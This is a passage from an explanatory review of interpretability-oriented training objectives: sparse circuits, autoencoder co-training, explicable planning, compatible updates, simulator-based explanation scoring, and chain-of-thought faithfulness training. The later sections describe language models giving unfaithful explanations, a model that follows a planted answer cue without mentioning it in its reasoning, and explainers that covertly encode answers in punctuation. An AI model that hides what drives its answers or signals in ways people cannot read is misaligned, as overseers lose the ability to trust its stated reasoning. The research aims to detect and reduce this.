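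A researcher needed about a day to understand each circuit, and the team chose the tasks because they looked simple. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. In a post on the difference between activation, circuit and weight sparsity, one of the researchers writes that having to train a new model is a drawback, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

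They have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with simple maps to translate between the two. Changing the unit that represents the type of quotation mark in a sparse model made its dense partner much more likely to produce the other type. The method might eventually help explain ordinary models, but the team calls the results preliminary.

### Checking the circuits

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori also ran the search on a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate, although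 there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people were opposite sexes. When both were the same sex, many of the resulting circuits chose the wrong pronoun almost every time. The full model gave the right one an average probability of 81 percent, so it must have been choosing pronouns in a different way from those circuits. Drori attributes the failure to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. But the sixteenfold reduction depends on a search of this kind, so it should be measured again with a better search method.

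*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. The researchers set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers test the rule on new text. This produced reliable rules for 15 percent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10 percent in Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights more readable, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that passes this test.

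### Fewer active units

A network can also keep all its connections but use only a few units at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 units in the main part of each layer to be active for any token. A language model read passages that activated a unit, described what they had in common, and used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50 percent for guessing. For a dense model with as many units as the sparse one, the figure was 67 percent, so most of the improvement came from sparsity, not the extra units.

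A sparser model can perform as well as a denser one if it is also wider. Across 35 models, those with 8 active units needed about 2.3 times as many units in total as those with 64 to predict text equally well. All of these models were tiny, and the trade-off may be different in large ones.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, work with existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. They remove connections between positions in the text while keeping the task loss below a chosen limit, $\tau$:

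$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{task}}\le\tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open attention connections in layer $l$. Training pushes harder to close connections when the loss is below the limit and less hard when it is above. A developer therefore chooses how much accuracy to give up, which is easier to judge than a value of $\lambda$. In the largest model, the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and only 0.44 percent of the attention connections stayed open. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. The rest of the network stays dense, so researchers still need other tools to interpret its units.

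### Training alongside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features chosen from a large set. Researchers usually train it on a finished model and name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

It is also possible to train the two together, so that the model learns activity that an autoencoder can easily describe. With an autoencoder at each of $n$ places in the model, the loss is

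$$L_{\text{task}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lambda_i\,\frac{R_i}{\lVert X_i\rVert}+S_i\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the reconstruction error and $S_i$ penalizes using many features. Dividing by the size of the activity, $\lVert X_i\rVert$, stops the model from reducing the error just by shrinking all its activity, much as rescaling did for the attribution priors.

The evidence comes from small experiments on a four-layer model that learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. After training, the experimenters discarded the original autoencoders and fitted new ones to check that the model itself had changed. With the same number of active features, the new autoencoders usually reconstructed the model's activity better than those fitted to an ordinary model, though this improvement was less reliable at one layer. The model's predictions were also slightly better, perhaps because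 the penalty reduced overfitting on the small dataset.

Nobody tested whether people understood the features any better. A model could improve these scores by packing several concepts into each feature, which would make the features harder to read, though the experimenters saw no sign of this. A later section covers tests with people, which have so far used features from vision models.

Korznikov and colleagues give more direct evidence for caution, because they used a model whose true units are known. Their results show that an autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activity well without finding the parts that produced it. They trained an autoencoder on one layer and compared its features with the true units. The normalised reconstruction error was below 4 percent, but the average similarity between a true unit and the closest feature was only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match.

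### Whose vocabulary the model uses

Suppose the pneumonia model had to read doctors' notes instead of a table. A concept bottleneck could include a unit for a history of asthma, and training would push that unit to detect asthma correctly. But $f$ could still learn from the data to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. The bottleneck trains the model to detect the physician's concepts, but not to use them as the physician would. If $f$ is a weighted sum, the physician can at least edit the asthma weight, as with logistic regression.

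In a sparse network, or one trained with an autoencoder, a researcher would first have to discover that some unit responds to asthma. But the researcher might also find a unit for something nobody had thought to list, such as whether a patient went straight to intensive care. A bottleneck has no label for that unless someone supplied one, and the information could leak unnoticed into the asthma score.

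The difference is smaller in recent language models, where the concepts often come from another model or a company's software rather than from the user. Steerling's library may describe a medical text in terms a physician would not choose, so the physician would have to learn what each label covers, much as a researcher has to learn what an unnamed unit does.

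## Putting the user's expectations and predictions into the objective

Short decision trees, sparse circuits and named concepts are researchers' guesses about what people will find easy to understand. Some objectives instead use people's own responses, rewarding a model for behaving as people expect or for how quickly they can predict its answers. Because consulting people is slow and expensive, these methods usually replace them for part of the training with something that predicts their responses.

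### Rewarding an agent for doing what people expect

The idea comes from robot planning. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) proposes choosing the plan that minimises a weighted sum of the plan's cost and its distance from the plan a human observer expects. The two plans can differ because the observer may misjudge what the robot can do. Planning researchers call behaviour *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects.

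Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, apply this to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions, its policy $\pi$, makes some sequences of states and actions more likely than others. The observer also thinks some sequences more likely than others, based on beliefs about the agent and its surroundings. If $p_\pi$ and $p_H$ are these two distributions, the agent should maximise

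$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;-\;\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi\,\|\,p_H\big)$$

The first term is the task reward $r$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the agent's behavior and the distribution the observer expects. It is zero only if the agent does everything exactly as often as the observer expects.

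The observer's beliefs are hidden, but the agent does not need to know all of them. Written out, the divergence satisfies

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\Big[\underbrace{\log T_H+\log \pi_H}_{u}\;-\;\log T-\log\pi\Big]$$

where $T$ is the true probability of the next state, $T_H$ is the probability the observer gives it, and $\pi_H$ is the policy the observer expects. The agent knows $\pi$ and can estimate $T$ from experience. Of the observer's two terms, it needs only the sum, $u$. Gong and Zhang therefore learn that one function without working out which beliefs produced it.

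To learn $u$, they show people pairs of short clips of the agent and ask which clip is closer to what they expected. If $u$ adds up to $U_1$ over the first clip and $U_2$ over the second, the formula for the probability that a person picks the first is

$$\frac{e^{U_1}}{e^{U_1}+e^{U_2}}$$

A difference of 1 in $u$ gives a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts $u$ until these probabilities fit the answers. Other researchers use the same formula to train agents on human preferences. They ask people which clip they like better, though, and a person may like a clip that they find surprising.

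Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four simulated maps, with a program playing the observer. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal. On two maps, the observer wrongly believed the agent might fall into a pit if it went near one. On the other two, the observer believed the agent would slip on ice and drive easily over sand. In fact, the agent handled ice well, but sand trapped it on one map and slowed it down on the other.

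| Map | Task reward: ordinary training | Task reward: explicable | Published explicability score: ordinary | Published explicability score: explicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first map | 97.5 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Pit, second map | 95.7 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Ice, and sand that traps the agent | 94.5 | 96.8 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Ice, and sand that slows the agent | 93.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 92.2 |

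Meeting the observer's expectations lowered the agent's reward by 1 or 2 points on three maps. The explicable agent detoured around the pits and crossed the sand where it only slowed the agent down. Where the sand would have trapped it, the agent avoided the sand, contrary to the observer's expectation. On that map it earned more reward than the ordinary agent, which should be impossible if ordinary training had found the best policy. Differences of a point or two may therefore partly reflect how well training went. Gong and Zhang also tuned $\lambda$ by hand.

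The published explicability scores are above 90 and follow the task rewards closely, although by definition the score cannot exceed zero. They may be the sum of the task reward and the true score. If so, the true scores on the first map would be −0.7 for the explicable agent and −4.9 for the ordinary one, a clearer difference than the table shows.

Training on expectations alone worked poorly. An agent that learned only from the observer's comparisons averaged 75 points on the first map and −51 on the map where sand was a trap. Another method, which trained one policy on the task and one on the comparisons and then multiplied their probabilities, averaged −179 on the map with the trap. If one policy prefers an action by 9 to 1 and the other prefers the alternative by 9 to 1, their product gives both actions the same probability, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

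In the test with people, a simulated car had to react when the vehicle in front slowed abruptly. Twelve of 14 participants expected the car to brake effectively on a sleety day, although the simulated road was slippery. An agent trained on the task reward alone changed lanes immediately. One trained only on the participants' comparisons braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the vehicle in front. The explicable agent braked, then changed lanes.

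Eleven new participants rated the three agents from 1 to 10. The explicable agent averaged 7.6, the one that only braked 5.9, and the one that changed lanes immediately 5.0. The differences were statistically significant, but the test compared all three agents at once, so it did not establish that the explicable agent was rated higher than the one that only braked. The participants also rated behaviour they had already watched, so the study does not show whether they could have predicted it.

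### Penalizing new errors after an update

Users form expectations about what a model will do and about when it is right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor whose software predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor does not know this, she may make worse decisions with the new version than with the old one.

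They measure how well an update preserves such trust with a *compatibility score*:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

where $h_1$ is the old version and $h_2$ the new one. To raise the score, they train the new version with the loss

$$L_c=L(x,y,h_2)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[h_1(x)=y\big]\,L(x,y,h_2)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary task loss, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the old version gave the right answer $y$ for input $x$ and 0 if it didn't. The formula therefore multiplies the loss by $1+\lambda$ on every case the old version got right, so $\lambda=1$ doubles the loss on those cases.

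The formula uses no data about users. It protects every case the old version got right, for everyone, because users may trust the old version on any of them. A developer who knew which cases a particular user trusted could protect only those and have more freedom on the rest. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) moves in this direction by using each user's own history of cases.

Bansal and colleagues also tried penalizing any difference between the new version's probabilities and the old version's. This worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable, so the new one learned some of its faults.

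To see how compatible ordinary updates are, they trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. Compatibility, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also got right, ranged from 40 to 76 percent. The lowest figure was for a logistic regression model of hospital deaths, even though its score for ranking patients had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. With compatibility that low, the update could have increased the number of right answers only if the old version was right at most 62.5 percent of the time. A model can rank patients better and still give worse yes-or-no answers if its cut-off is badly placed, which may account for some of the incompatibility.

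The new loss let the researchers raise compatibility partway with little effect on the ranking score, but raising it further made predictions noticeably worse.

They tested how updates affect people in a game about spotting defective objects. Players saw an object and a recommendation from an assistant called Marvin, which was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Players could also pay to have the answer computed, which brought their earnings for that round to zero. Always accepting earned nothing on average, so players made money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

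After 75 rounds, an update made Marvin 85 percent accurate. For one group of players, Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and the players earned more. For another group, it failed on new kinds of objects. These players earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again when it would fail. The researchers designed these updates by hand, so the game shows that compatibility matters to users but does not test models trained with the new loss.

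Training with this loss also doesn't show users what has improved. Players who had learned to reject Marvin's advice on all blue squares could keep rejecting it on large ones, where it was now right. They would lose no money, but they would not earn the 4 cents.

### When users expect the wrong thing

A model that does what its users expect gives them little reason to change their minds. The doctors on the pneumonia project looked into the asthma rule because it surprised them. If the model had predicted a high risk for asthmatics, as they expected, they would have had no reason to look. In the driving study, someone who watches the car brake before it changes lanes might even conclude that braking works on sleet. Gong and Zhang assume that observers' beliefs do not easily change as they watch, which they consider reasonable for ingrained biases but not for people who lack information.

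Acting on a mistaken expectation can also be dangerous. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, imagine a robot passing a box to a co-worker who expects it to put the box within easy reach. The co-worker cannot see that a cup near that spot is full. If the robot does as expected, it may knock the cup over and cause an electric shock.

One reply is that $\lambda$ sets a price on meeting expectations, and the agent will refuse if the price is too high, as it did where sand would have trapped it. But task reward and explicability have no common unit, so a developer cannot tell in advance how much reward a given $\lambda$ will sacrifice. Hanni and colleagues therefore replace it with a limit on lost performance:

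$$\max_\pi\; V_H^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi(s)\ge\delta\,V^*(s)\ \text{ for every state } s$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the total reward the policy actually earns on average, $V^*$ is the most any policy could earn, and $V_H^\pi$ is what the policy would earn if the observer's beliefs were true. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, the agent can give up at most a tenth of the best possible reward.

In one example, an agent has to walk past a cliff. The shortest route runs along the edge and earns 94 points, but the observer thinks the agent might slip there. The longest detour earns 90 points, and falling earns far less. Setting $\delta$ to 90/94, or about 0.96, therefore allows every detour and rules out falling.

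The researchers also tested the method on a robot that brings a napkin to a dining table. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin beside a vase, out of the diner's reach, because the vase restricted its arm, but the diner expected the napkin next to the plate. With $\delta$ at 0.85, the robot moved its base closer to the diner and put the napkin by the plate. With $\delta$ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first.

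A limit like this is easier to understand than $\lambda$, but a fraction of the reward is only meaningful if the reward scale has a sensible zero. If the best policy earned −10, a $\delta$ of 0.9 would require at least −9, which no policy could reach. The method also assumes that the robot already has an accurate model of the observer's beliefs. Finding every best policy took 90 minutes on a grid with 16 positions, although a greedy search found one of them in about a second.

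Both $\lambda$ and $\delta$ limit the harm from a user's mistake, but the agent can correct the mistake only by telling the user something. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) lets the agent choose between following the expected plan and following a better one while explaining what the observer has got wrong. A weight, $\alpha$, sets how heavily a worse plan is penalized relative to a longer explanation. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the agent follows its own best plan and gives the shortest explanation that makes this plan look best to the observer as well. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) drops the assumption that the observer's beliefs are fixed and accounts for how the observer's expectations change with each action the robot takes.

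### Timing people as they predict a model

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, also treat a penalty as a prior belief about models, but they measure the prior by experiment. They look for the model $M$ that maximises

$$p(M\mid X)\;\propto\;p(X\mid M)\,p(M)$$

where $X$ is the data. The first factor is the same for all models that are comfortably above a chosen accuracy, so the second decides between them. It depends on how quickly people can work out the model's answers:

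$$p(M)\;\propto\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;t_{\max}-\bar t(x_n,M)\big)$$

Here $\bar t(x_n,M)$ is the average time people take to work out what $M$ predicts for input $x_n$, and $t_{\max}$ is a cap. If the cap were 60 seconds, a model whose prediction people worked out in 15 seconds would score 45, and one that took them 40 seconds would score 20. Wrong answers do not lower the score, though participants were right more than 85 percent of the time.

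Training cannot follow the gradient of a person's response time, so the researchers choose among finished models:

1. Train several hundred models with varied settings and discard those below the accuracy threshold.
2. Give people a quiz on one model. They see a decision tree and the values of the features it uses, and have to say what the tree predicts.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the response times so far. It estimates the time $\mu$ for each untested model, with an uncertainty $\sigma$, by assuming that models which rely on similar features take similar times.
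4. Test the model with the lowest $\mu-\sigma$ next, and repeat.

Suppose one untested model has an estimated time of 20 seconds, give or take 1, and another has 22 seconds, give or take 6. The rule picks the second, because 22 − 6 = 16 is lower than 20 − 1 = 19. The second model is probably slower, but it has a better chance of being much faster, and testing it gives the Gaussian process more information.

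People cannot follow a neural network by hand, so the researchers fit a small decision tree to its behaviour near each input and would time people following the tree instead. Where the network's prediction is constant around an input, no tree is needed, and the formula counts the response time as zero.

| Dataset | Examples | Candidate models | Minimum accuracy | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
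| Synthetic | 90,000 | 500 decision trees | 0.90 | none |
| Mushrooms: edible or poisonous | 8,000 | 500 decision trees | 0.95 | 9 |
| Census: income above $50,000 | 20,000 | 500 decision trees | 0.80 | 7 |
| Forests: type of tree cover | 580,000 | 250 neural networks | 0.75 | none |

Lage and colleagues first ran simulations on all four datasets, using a formula in place of people. They used four common proxies for simplicity: the average path length through a tree, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features in the whole tree. The best model by one proxy often ranked far down by another. They also found better models by measuring the right proxy on a small sample of inputs than by measuring the wrong one on 1,000. This is the main argument for asking people, who can judge only a few cases but are the ones who have to understand the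 model.

The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning. Each answered eight questions on each of ten models, then on two models that the proxies had picked. Average response times fell over the ten rounds and ended close to those for the proxies' models. With so few participants, the differences were not statistically significant. Participants might also have become faster through practice, so the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person's average time changed by only about two seconds.

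On the mushroom data, the search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths, while on the census data it settled on one with the fewest features. The proxies can rank trees differently because they count different things. For example, a tree that tests whether someone is over 30, over 40 and over 50 uses only one feature, but its paths can be three tests long, whereas a tree with one test on age and one on education uses two features and has paths of at most two tests.

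Both kinds of complexity probably slow people down in the quiz, since each extra feature adds a value to find in the list and each extra question adds a step. If so, which kind matters more would depend on the trees that a dataset produces. Lage and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with one search per dataset the difference could be due to chance. Still, a developer who penalises average path length, as in tree regularisation, should not assume that this penalty suits every task. Lage and colleagues also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

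A pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, shows how noisy the measurements can be. Thirty-three people averaged 31.6 seconds per question on a tree with medium path length, and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with long paths, a difference well within the margin of error. A full search with samples of this size would have cost about $1,000, so the researchers used a small group of people who each saw every model.

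The quiz measures how quickly people can follow an explanation in front of them, not whether they remember anything about the model or could predict it unaided. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) add that participants in such tasks can sometimes guess the answer without looking at the explanation.

### A student model in place of a person

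In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) train a second model to make the predictions so that they don't have to consult people. This model, the student $S$, learns to reproduce the answers of the model being explained, the teacher $T$, from a small number of examples. An explainer, $E_\phi$, marks the words or image patches that mattered to the teacher, and the method optimises the explainer's settings, $\phi$.

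Training works at two levels. The student's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x),T(x)\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{expl}}\big(E_S(x),E_\phi(x)\big)$$

The first term penalizes the student for giving different answers from the teacher. The second penalizes it for relying on different parts of the input, where $E_S$ is an explanation of the student's own answer. The explainer's settings then minimise

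$$L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),T(x)\big)$$

on new examples, where $\theta^*(\phi)$ are the weights that the student learned with the help of those explanations. An explanation is therefore good if a student that has learned from it can later predict the teacher without it. Training a student from scratch after every change to $\phi$ would take far too long, so Fernandes and colleagues update the student and the explainer in turn, one step at a time.

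The teacher stays fixed, unlike the models in most explanation-aware training. The explainer is simple. The models contain dozens or hundreds of attention heads, each of which gives some parts of the input more weight than others, and the explainer learns how much each head should contribute to the explanation. Most heads end up contributing nothing.

The table gives results for the smallest and largest training sets. The first four rows show the percentage of answers on which student and teacher agreed, and the last two show the correlation between their scores.

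| Task | Examples for the student | No explanations | Best standard explanations | Learned explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 500 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| Movie reviews | 2,000 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Photographs | 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Photographs | 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Quality of translations | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Quality of translations | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

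Learned explanations helped a lot on movie reviews when the student had few examples. On the other tasks, they were about as good as the best standard method. But no standard method was best throughout, so a developer without learned explanations would have to try several.

Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with people's reasons. On movie reviews, the learned explanations scored 0.73 for matching human highlights, compared with 0.68 for the best standard method and 0.5 for chance. The single attention head that best matched the highlights scored 0.75, but finding it requires already having the highlights. For photographs, three volunteers ranked four kinds of heat map by how closely each resembled the way they would explain a similar decision, and the learned ones came first.

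These comparisons measure plausibility. Nobody tested whether the explanations help a person predict the teacher's outputs, though the student was meant to stand in for one. The student may be a poor substitute, because training directly adjusts its attention to match the explanation, whereas a person who sees highlighted words has to guess what they imply about the next review. Also, the student's own explanations always came from attention, which may have favored attention-based explanations of the teacher over gradient-based ones.

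A stand-in can also learn to read signals that mean nothing to people. In some earlier work, the student saw an explanation with each new input, and explainers learned to encode the teacher's answer by highlighting only punctuation or very common words. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system used punctuation in much the same way. Fernandes and colleagues prevent such codes by showing the student explanations only during training, when it already sees the teacher's answer and a code for it would add nothing.

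The explainer can still favour patterns that help a network learn but that people would overlook or misread. This risk also applies when the simulator is a language model, even though it reads explanations written in ordinary words.

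## Training language models so that their explanations predict their behaviour

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which most users find easier to follow than a heat map or a decision tree. But it learned to do this from people's explanations of human decisions, so its explanations can be plausible but unfaithful. Some researchers therefore score an explanation by whether a simulator who has read it can predict the model's other answers. Several groups now train models on that score.

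### Altering the question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it is not. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would behave.

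*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation of one answer lets an observer predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. Chen and colleagues measure it with two numbers. *Precision* is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x')=o(x')\big]$$

Here $C$ is the set of altered questions to which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the observer's prediction for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. *Generality* measures how varied the questions in $C$ are. "Humans do not eat meat" implies answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", whether or not those answers match the model's.

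With online workers as the observers, GPT-4's explanations of yes-or-no factual answers had a precision of 81 to 84 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Writing the explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.02), although raters' plausibility judgments correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not improve precision. Chen and colleagues suggested training on the simulatability score itself, with a language model as the observer.

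Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already tried something similar, though their simulator predicted the answer to the original question and not an altered one. They trained two models together: a task model that answered questions and explained its answers, and a simulator that predicted those answers. The task model could succeed trivially by restating its answer in the explanation, so the explanation loss also penalized explanations that gave the answer away on their own:

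$$L_{\text{exp}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\Big[\alpha\log p_\phi(\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i)-(1-\alpha)\log p_\phi(\hat y_i\mid \hat e_i)\Big]$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the probability the simulator gives to the task model's answer $\hat y_i$, $x_i$ is the question, $\hat e_i$ is the explanation, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. With the more stable training method, only one of four changes in the final score was statistically significant. In that case, the explanations had lowered the simulator's accuracy by 16 points, after adjusting for leaked answers, and joint training reduced that drop to 10 points. Altering the question makes restating the answer much less useful, because the new question may have a different answer.

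### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In the main experiments, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the altered question leaves the cue out. In a more general version, a language model alters the question itself, for example by changing "most" to "least".
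2. Run the model on both questions and keep its reasoning on the original.
3. Show a simulator the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the answer to the altered question. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite any reasoning that failed, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model toward the reasoning that passed and away from the reasoning that failed.

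The loss for a question $x$ is

$$L=-R\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\log\big(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

where $r^+$ is reasoning that passed, $r^-$ is reasoning that failed, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that came with them. The multiplier $\lambda$, set to 0.4, makes the second term count for less, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite.

The reward weight $R$ depends on a second simulator that sees the model's answer but not its reasoning. An example gets a weight of 5 if the reasoning changes whether the prediction is correct. The second simulator is mostly wrong when a cue has changed the model's answer, because it rarely guesses that this has happened. A high weight therefore rewards the model for mentioning the cue, but also for following it. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large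 models, while higher values could increase it.

The method does not penalize a model for following a cue. In one physics question about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, a comment in the text marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote only that this was the right answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, wrote that the marked answer seemed physically wrong, and gave the marked answer anyway. The answer is still wrong, but a reader can now tell that the model would have answered "twice as much" without the comment.

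### Planted cues and ordinary questions

For planted cues, Hase and Potts report the geometric mean of two rates: the share of answers changed by a cue that the simulator detects, and the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies. A simulator that detected a quarter of the changed answers and raised no false alarms would score 50. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a simulator could score well by always predicting that cues have no effect.

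On exam questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points. On four other datasets, covering moral judgments, law and logical entailment, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. On the entailment questions, the simulator detected 12 percent of the changed answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent. The simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gains came from the reasoning. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points.

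Much of the improvement carried over to new material. Scores also rose on cues absent from training, and a smaller model trained on general exam questions went from 25 to 72 on medical ones. When the researchers told a Qwen model exactly how they would test its reasoning, without training it, its score rose by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

When a language model altered the questions more freely, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. This figure is plain accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the 35 points, but it is clearly small. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers and not its reasoning, since the simulator that saw only the answers improved too. On general exam questions there was no gain. Training on planted cues also did not improve results on the freely altered questions.

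One reason may be that the model cannot tell what it needs to explain. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it had not seen. It ended up guessing which cue to discuss. A freely altered question poses the same difficulty because it can change almost anything, and a short explanation can cover only the changes its writer anticipates.

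Rewriting the model's failed reasoning let it reach a score of 78 in two hours, while ordinary reinforcement learning took more than ten. Reinforcement learning depends on the model producing good reasoning by chance, whereas rewriting supplies an example directly. Rewriting also led to better results on unfamiliar cues, 81 compared with 67, and did not make the reasoning longer. However, at most 70 to 80 percent of rewrites succeeded for freely altered questions, compared with almost all for planted cues, where the rewrite only had to mention the cue.

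The method largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Training on these cues raised the score from 53 to 57, while training on persuasive cues raised it from 34 to 72. The model learned the dissuading examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. Even after this training, a warning may have affected the model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning.

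### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

If a model's explanation and behaviour disagree, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, use one objective for both. They ask the model a general question $q$ about how it behaves, such as how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and it writes an explanation $e$. Separately, they give it a specific request $x$, and it produces a response $y$. A score $\phi(e,y)$ is high when the explanation predicts the response, and training minimises

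$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;e\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\phi(e,y)\big]$$

The model does not see the response when it writes the explanation, or the explanation when it writes the response. Each training step follows the gradient

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lambda\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\big)\,\phi(e,y)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how training is divided between the two directions, rather than the strength of a penalty. At $\lambda=0$, the score is used to train only the explanations, and at $\lambda=1$, only the behaviour. In each case, a separate penalty keeps the other one close to where it started.

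Pres and colleagues first tested the explanation direction on a problem with exact answers. They taught a model to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. For 50 of the coins, the model also learned to state the probability of heads. It could imitate the other 50 but could not say how biased they were.

They then trained the model's statements about 40 of those coins, scoring each stated bias by the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under that bias. If ten flips contain seven heads, for example, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −6.1, 0.5 scores −6.9 and 0.3 scores −9.5. The model can therefore improve its score only by describing its own flips more accurately, and it doesn't need to be told the true bias.

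This training excluded the last ten coins. For those coins, the $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect match) between the bias the model stated and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins scored 0.62. Ten coins are too few to distinguish these scores, but the first model had clearly learned something about reporting biases in general.

The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B with requests that a model might reasonably refuse. The model wrote a two- or three-sentence rule for each category of request. A jury made up of the same language model, prompted to judge from the perspective of several ethical theories, scored whether each response followed the rule.

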